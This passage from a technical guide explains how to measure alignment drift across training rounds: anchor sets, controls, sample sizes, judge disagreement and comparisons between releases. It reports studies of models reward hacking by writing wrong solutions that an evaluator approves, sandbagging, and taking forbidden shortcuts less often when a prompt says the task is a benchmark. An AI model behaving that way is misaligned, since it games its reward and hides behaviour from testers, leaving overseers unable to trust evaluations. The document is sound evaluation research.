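If the developer tests each model only on the newest attacks, the result is 90% every time, which hides two changes. Refusals on test 1 fall from 90% to 70% across the series, so the models are losing old defences. The round 1 model also does worse on each later test, so the attacks are getting harder and the newer models have learned to refuse some that the round 1 model does not.

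At least one test should stay the same in every round. This *anchor set* makes rounds comparable, but it becomes less informative as developers react to its results. Fresh questions avoid that problem but may be easier or harder than the old ones, so the developer should give them to older models too. If the score on the anchor set rises from 80% to 92% between rounds 1 and 5, while the same two models score 78% and 83% on fresh questions, seven of the twelve points probably reflect fitting to the anchor set. A third set, used only on models that might be released, stays informative longer because few decisions depend on it.

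### What to record in each round

Each failure covered so far has its own warning signs, and most are cheap to measure:

| Measurement | Pattern to investigate |
|---|---|
| KL divergence from the previous and the original model | Small steps, but a growing distance from the original |
| Proxy score and trusted score | The proxy rises while the trusted score falls |
| Pass@1, pass@k and number of distinct methods | Pass@1 rises while either of the others falls |
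| Token entropy | A collapse or a sudden rise |
| Answer length | Answers grow without a gain in length-controlled quality |
| Success of old and new attacks | Old attacks start working again |
| Refusals of harmless requests that resemble attacks | Refusals rise |
| Scores for separate skills and groups of prompts | One falls while the average rises |

The trusted score matters most. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) points out that the reward and the KL divergence, the two curves developers usually watch, can both look healthy during overoptimisation. Developers often skip the separate quality test that would reveal the problem, or run it only on the final checkpoint.

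*Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) describes a method that rewards a model based on a second model's answers to questions about the first model's solutions. Late in training, accuracy dropped sharply while the reward kept rising, because the model had learned to write wrong solutions that the evaluator approved. Stopping training early avoided the collapse but did not fix the evaluator's weakness. Giving the evaluator correct answers for as little as 1% of prompts prevented the collapse.

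For tasks without answer keys, a trusted score has to come from people or from judges not used in training. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* trains against one automated judge and evaluates with three others from different model families. This makes the result less likely to depend on one judge's quirks, although judges from different families can still share a bias.

How often to measure depends on how quickly the fault develops. Tava's attackers met the criterion for reduced variety at round 12 but not at rounds 4 or 8, so an experiment that ended at round 8 would have missed it.

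### Controls that identify the cause

A decline in the table doesn't reveal its cause. For that, the developer has to change one part of the loop at a time:

| Control | If the failure disappears | If it remains |
|---|---|---|
| Reset start, with the same reference and data | It was building up in the weights | The data, judge or reference is enough |
| One long round with the same budget | It needs repeated rounds | The amount of training is enough |
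| One long round on all the data the chain produced | The order of training matters | The data are enough |
| Frozen reward model | Retraining the reward model contributes | Retraining isn't needed |
| Frozen opponent in red-teaming | The opponent's changes contribute | One side's training is enough |

Suppose a trait appears in 10% of the original model's answers and 40% after five rounds. It reaches 38% if the developer freezes the reward model, 15% if each round starts from the original model, and 12% if the training happens in one long round. Retraining the reward model then explains little of the growth, and the trait probably builds up in the weights from round to round. To check whether a weaker effective penalty explains the growth instead, the developer would also train a single run until it had moved as far from the original model as the five rounds did.

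The long round should save checkpoints after the same numbers of gradient steps as the chain. Otherwise, the chain might look better only because its last checkpoint came before a decline that occurs in both runs.

Each arm also needs several random seeds. If scores from otherwise identical chains have a standard deviation of two points, the difference between one chain and one control has a standard error of about 2.8 points. Differences under about 5.5 points could easily be due to chance, even with an unlimited number of test questions. Using four seeds per arm halves that threshold.

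### How many answers a test needs

Before training begins, the developer should choose the smallest change worth detecting. To distinguish a failure rate of $p_1$ from one of $p_2$, each model needs about

$$n=\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,\big[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\big]}{(p_2-p_1)^2}$$

independent answers. The constants give an 80% chance of detecting the change with a two-sided test at the 5% level.

| Change in failure rate | Answers needed from each model |
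|---|---|
| 1% to 3% | 800 |
| 1% to 2% | 2,300 |
| 1% to 1.5% | 7,700 |
| 1% to 1.25% | 28,000 |

Detecting a rise in the failure rate from 1% to 2% takes about 2,300 answers per model. A few hundred are far too few, since even a model with no failures in 300 answers could have a true failure rate of 1%.

Slow drift is easy to miss if each model is compared only with its predecessor. If the failure rate starts at 1% and rises by a quarter of a percentage point per round, detecting the first increase takes about 28,000 answers per model. After four rounds the rate has reached 2%, and 2,300 answers each from the original and latest models are enough to detect the difference.

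Errors by the judge further increase the number of answers needed. If a judge catches 90% of real failures and wrongly flags 1% of good answers, true failure rates of 1% and 2% are measured as about 1.9% and 2.8%. The developer needs about 4,500 answers per model to detect this difference. Repeated answers to the same question also provide less information than answers to different questions, because they tend to succeed or fail together.

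### Repeated looks, stopping and rollback

Repeated tests make a false alarm more likely. Over ten rounds, testing each round at the 0.5% significance level keeps the overall chance of a false alarm below 5%. Detecting a rise from 1% to 2% then takes about 3,900 answers per model, compared with 2,300 at the 5% level.

Another option is to retest with new questions when a result is significant at the 5% level. A false alarm has only about a 2.5% chance of recurring in the same direction. The retest should be larger than the original test, because if each test has an 80% chance of detecting a real change, the chance that both detect it is only 64%.

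A developer could pause training whenever a warning sign appears and stop if a retest confirms it. Before continuing, the developer should require evidence that any increase in harm is smaller than a limit set in advance. A test that finds no significant harm is not enough, because a small test rarely finds any.

Going back to an earlier round means restoring its data, reward model and reference model as well as its weights. Restoring the weights alone may not remove a fault, since Llama 2's third version got worse at rhyming even though training had restarted from the base model. The chosen checkpoint also needs a new test, because if it was picked for its high score, part of that score was probably luck.

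A similar selection effect can create a false trend. OpenAI measures *monitorability*, which is how well a monitor can predict a model's behaviour, for example from its written reasoning. In one of its tests, monitorability seemed to drop late in a reinforcement learning run. Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*, traced the drop to how the test chose its problems. It scored the monitor only on problems where a prompt change seemed to make the model sandbag (deliberately do badly). Late in training, the prompt change had little real effect, so many of the chosen problems had qualified by chance and contained no sandbagging to detect.

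Guan and colleagues now use 60% of the samples to decide whether a problem qualifies and the rest to calculate the score. Under the new rule, fewer than 10% of problems qualified from about step 600 onwards, so OpenAI considers the later scores too unreliable to report.

### Calibrating a test for drift

Most studies of behavioural change don't report the smallest change their tests could detect. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) borrows a method from laboratory measurement, where people check a scale against itself and against known weights before they trust it.

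The two main tests measure whether a model declines unnecessary power or resources and whether it accepts being stopped or modified. Each has 30 questions in six wordings. A third test uses 35 harmful requests from an existing benchmark. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model classifies the answers.

To see how much the test's results vary by chance, Kaplan had each model answer every question twice. The true difference between the two sets of answers is zero because they come from the same model. Across 40 comparisons on the self-interest test, a typical measured difference was about three percentage points, but positive and negative differences partly cancelled, so the average was 0.6 points. The 95% confidence interval excluded zero in two of the 40 comparisons, the number expected by chance.

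To give models known doses of harmful training, Kaplan fine-tuned copies of Qwen3.5-9B, which can reason before it answers, on 6,000 medical questions and varied the share of subtly harmful answers. A comparison model was trained on correct answers to the same questions. This separates the effect of the harmful content from the effect of fine-tuning itself, which can be large. Fine-tuning on correct medical advice alone lowered refusals of harmful requests by 31 points in Qwen with reasoning off and by 19 points in a Llama model.

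The table shows the change in the share of aligned answers on the self-interest test, in percentage points:

| Harmful share of training data | 25% | 50% | 75% | 90% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning on | 0.0 | −0.9 | −1.2 | −8.7 | −12.1 |
| Reasoning off | −4.7 | −15.0 | −30.4 | −36.1 | −42.9 |

The model trained on 75% harmful answers seemed unchanged with reasoning on, but it gave aligned answers 30 percentage points less often with reasoning off. Its internal activity had also moved 71% of the way to that of the model trained only on harmful answers. Just 256 tokens of reasoning hid about four fifths of the behavioural change. Kaplan therefore recommends testing models with reasoning on and off. A developer who changed the reasoning budget between training rounds could mistake the budget's effect for a change in the weights.

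On the self-interest test, the instrument can reliably detect changes as small as about 3 points in Qwen with reasoning on, and 6.5 to 11 points in Qwen with reasoning off or in Llama. On harmful requests, the smallest change it can reliably detect is 11 to 23 points. When it finds no change, the results include how large a change it could have missed. For the 75% model with reasoning on, it could have missed a change of up to 3 points in either direction, and differences between servers could add about 3 more.

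These limits are too coarse to detect a rise from 1% to 2%. Narrowing them would take more questions rather than a better judge, because the judge caused only 2% to 16% of the variation. The judge may matter more for rare failures, where a few false alarms can outnumber real cases.

In a preliminary run covering seven traits, the self-interest score fell by about 18 points while the overall score fell by 2.6, which was within the noise, so a single overall score would have hidden the change. Kaplan tested single rounds of fine-tuning on two small models, so the study shows how to measure drift but not whether drift builds up over rounds.

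### When evaluators disagree

Two judges can give different accounts of the same training run. Abahana (2026), in *When RLHF Fails*, followed the reward model's score and the scores of two outside judges, one from Anthropic and one from OpenAI, through the training of small GPT-2-scale models. Each step from one checkpoint to the next gets a label based on which scores rose and fell:

| | Main judge's score rises | Main judge's score falls |
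|---|---|---|
| Reward rises | Stable alignment | Reward hacking |
| Reward falls | Proxy under-alignment | Optimisation collapse |

A separate label, evaluator gaming, applies when the two outside judges' scores move in opposite directions. This happened in 14 of 31 steps when Abahana compared average scores, but in only 75 of 1,920 comparisons of individual prompts. Only five of the 14 cases remained when Abahana ignored changes of up to 0.05 on the ten-point scale, and only one remained at 0.1. "Gaming" is therefore too strong a word for most of them, and a developer should set a minimum change for counting a disagreement between judges.

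Averages can also hide failures. In 3 of 12 training settings, no step counted as reward hacking on average, but some did on individual prompts. Noise can also produce this pattern. In the most aggressive setting, the four combinations in the table occurred 26, 37, 27 and 30 times, close to the even split that random changes would give. Abahana scored each answer once per judge and did not repeat training with different seeds. Scoring two sets of answers from the same checkpoint, as Kaplan did, would show how many apparent failures occur when the model has not changed.

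Judges can also change during a long project, since providers sometimes update models without changing their names. If developers save every answer, they can rescore the whole series with one version of the judge. Rescoring a small set of human-labeled answers over time would show whether the judge has shifted.

When the same judge scores a model before and after a change, the judge's biases cancel out only if they affect both models equally. If a judge favours long answers and each round of training makes answers longer, the bias raises the scores further each round, which looks like improvement. Kaplan's argument that using the same judge cancels out its biases does not hold in this case.

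### Comparing different releases

Comparisons between public releases are harder to interpret, because much more than one round of training has changed. Ford, Van Doren and Dix (2026), in *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs*, gave the same 726 adversarial prompts to four models that accept images and later to their successors. Half the prompts contained images. People rated how harmful the answers were, and these are the shares of attacks that succeeded:

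| Models | With images: older | With images: newer | Text only: older | Text only: newer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and GPT-5 | 6.7% | 27.4% | 4.3% | 26.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 and 4.5 | Under 3% | 19% | Under 3% | 20% |
| Pixtral 12B and Large | 72% | 50% | 63% | 60% |
| Qwen VL Plus and Omni | 36% | 35.4% | 32% | 33.5% |

Ford and colleagues conclude that safety does not improve steadily from one release to the next. The rates support this for these prompts, but they also write that GPT's text-only rate fell by 4%, a claim that contradicts those rates.

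The results can't show that repeated alignment training made the models less safe. The newer models differed from the old ones in size, design and training data, and any moderation filters could have changed too. The raters also changed, from 17 people to 12. Ford and colleagues' statistical model allows for some raters being stricter than others, but it can separate strictness from a change in the models only if enough people rated both generations. Having the new raters score a sample of the old answers would directly test for a difference in strictness.

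Refusals also complicate the comparison, because they count as harmless and the newer GPT and Claude models refused less often. If 30% of the answers a model gives when it doesn't refuse are harmful, attacks succeed 3% of the time when it refuses 90% of these prompts and 15% of the time when it refuses 50%. Users then receive five times as many harmful answers, even though the share of answers that are harmful hasn't changed. Reporting refusals separately would show whether the model refused less often or its answers became more harmful.

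### What developers publish about training

AI companies describe their safety tests in *system cards*, which usually focus on the released model. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, the company tested several snapshots during training, some with safety training and some without, and based its decision about safeguards on the release candidates and on trends during training. For many dangerous abilities, the card reports the highest score from any snapshot. Reporting the highest score is cautious when a higher score means more danger, but it doesn't show whether the ability was rising or falling.

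Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 also uses final snapshots unless it states otherwise. It reports slightly more misaligned behaviour in these models than in Claude Opus 5, but less than in Mythos 5. Outsiders can therefore follow changes between releases more easily than changes between training rounds.

OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) tracks monitorability during two large reinforcement learning runs. Monitorability rose early and then changed little. Two runs can't rule out a decline with much more training, and OpenAI notes that its tests may be unrealistic or that models may recognise them as tests.

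In April 2026, OpenAI ran its monitorability tests on older models and added the results to their system cards, with scores for o3, GPT-5, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 and partial results for o1. Developers can fill in missing results this way only if the older models are still available. The models are separate releases, so the scores don't show what happened between rounds of training.

### When models recognise the tests

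A series can also mislead if later models recognise tests more often and behave differently when they do. Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned being tested significantly more often than earlier models, with only modest effects on its behaviour so far.

Another measure rose across later releases. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) collects Anthropic's figures for the share of audit transcripts in which a model's internal activity linked awareness of a test to something it did. The share was 32% for Opus 5, 35% for Mythos 5.1, 36% for Opus 5.5 and 43% for Mythos 5.2. cheema criticises Anthropic for not reporting how much this awareness changed behaviour, or in which direction.

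A small experiment suggests that the effect can be large. peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, gave two Claude models a task that tempted them to take a forbidden shortcut. In some runs, the prompt began with a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark:

| | Without the line | With the line |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 57% | 53% |
| Fable 5.2 | 34% | 7% |

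Without the line, the share of runs with a shortcut was 23 percentage points lower for the newer model than for the older one. With the line, it was 46 points lower. The improvement could therefore look twice as large on a test that models recognise as a benchmark. The post calls its results tentative, and they come from one task.

Kaplan found no sign that recognising tests explained the drift results. Answers to the questions that looked most like tests drifted no more or less than the others. That is reassuring about accidental drift, but it doesn't rule out a model hiding its behaviour on purpose. Developers can run part of each round's test with and without a statement that it is a test, and track the difference in results. They can also use prompts from real conversations and compare the model's answers with internal measurements. Those measurements need a control, because training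 on correct advice moved Kaplan's measure of power-seeking about twice as far as adding harmful content afterwards did.

### Keeping the cost down

Testing ten models on ten tests with 2,300 answers each takes 230,000 answers. Training the controls usually takes more compute than the testing does. One chain and three controls, each run with four seeds, make 16 training series, so developers will probably have to run the full comparison on small models and only parts of it on large ones.

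A developer can record KL divergence, length, entropy and the proxy score every round with little effort, along with results on the anchor set and a small trusted test. The developer can leave the full table until a model is being considered for release or warning signs appear, provided they keep every round's weights and answers.

Automatic warnings can help people decide which prompts to review. Abahana trained a simple classifier to predict which prompts would show reward hacking at the next checkpoint, using only measurements from the current one. It caught 79% of the cases, but only about one warning in six was correct. Its training data also included other examples from the same prompts and training runs, so it might do worse on new prompts or runs.
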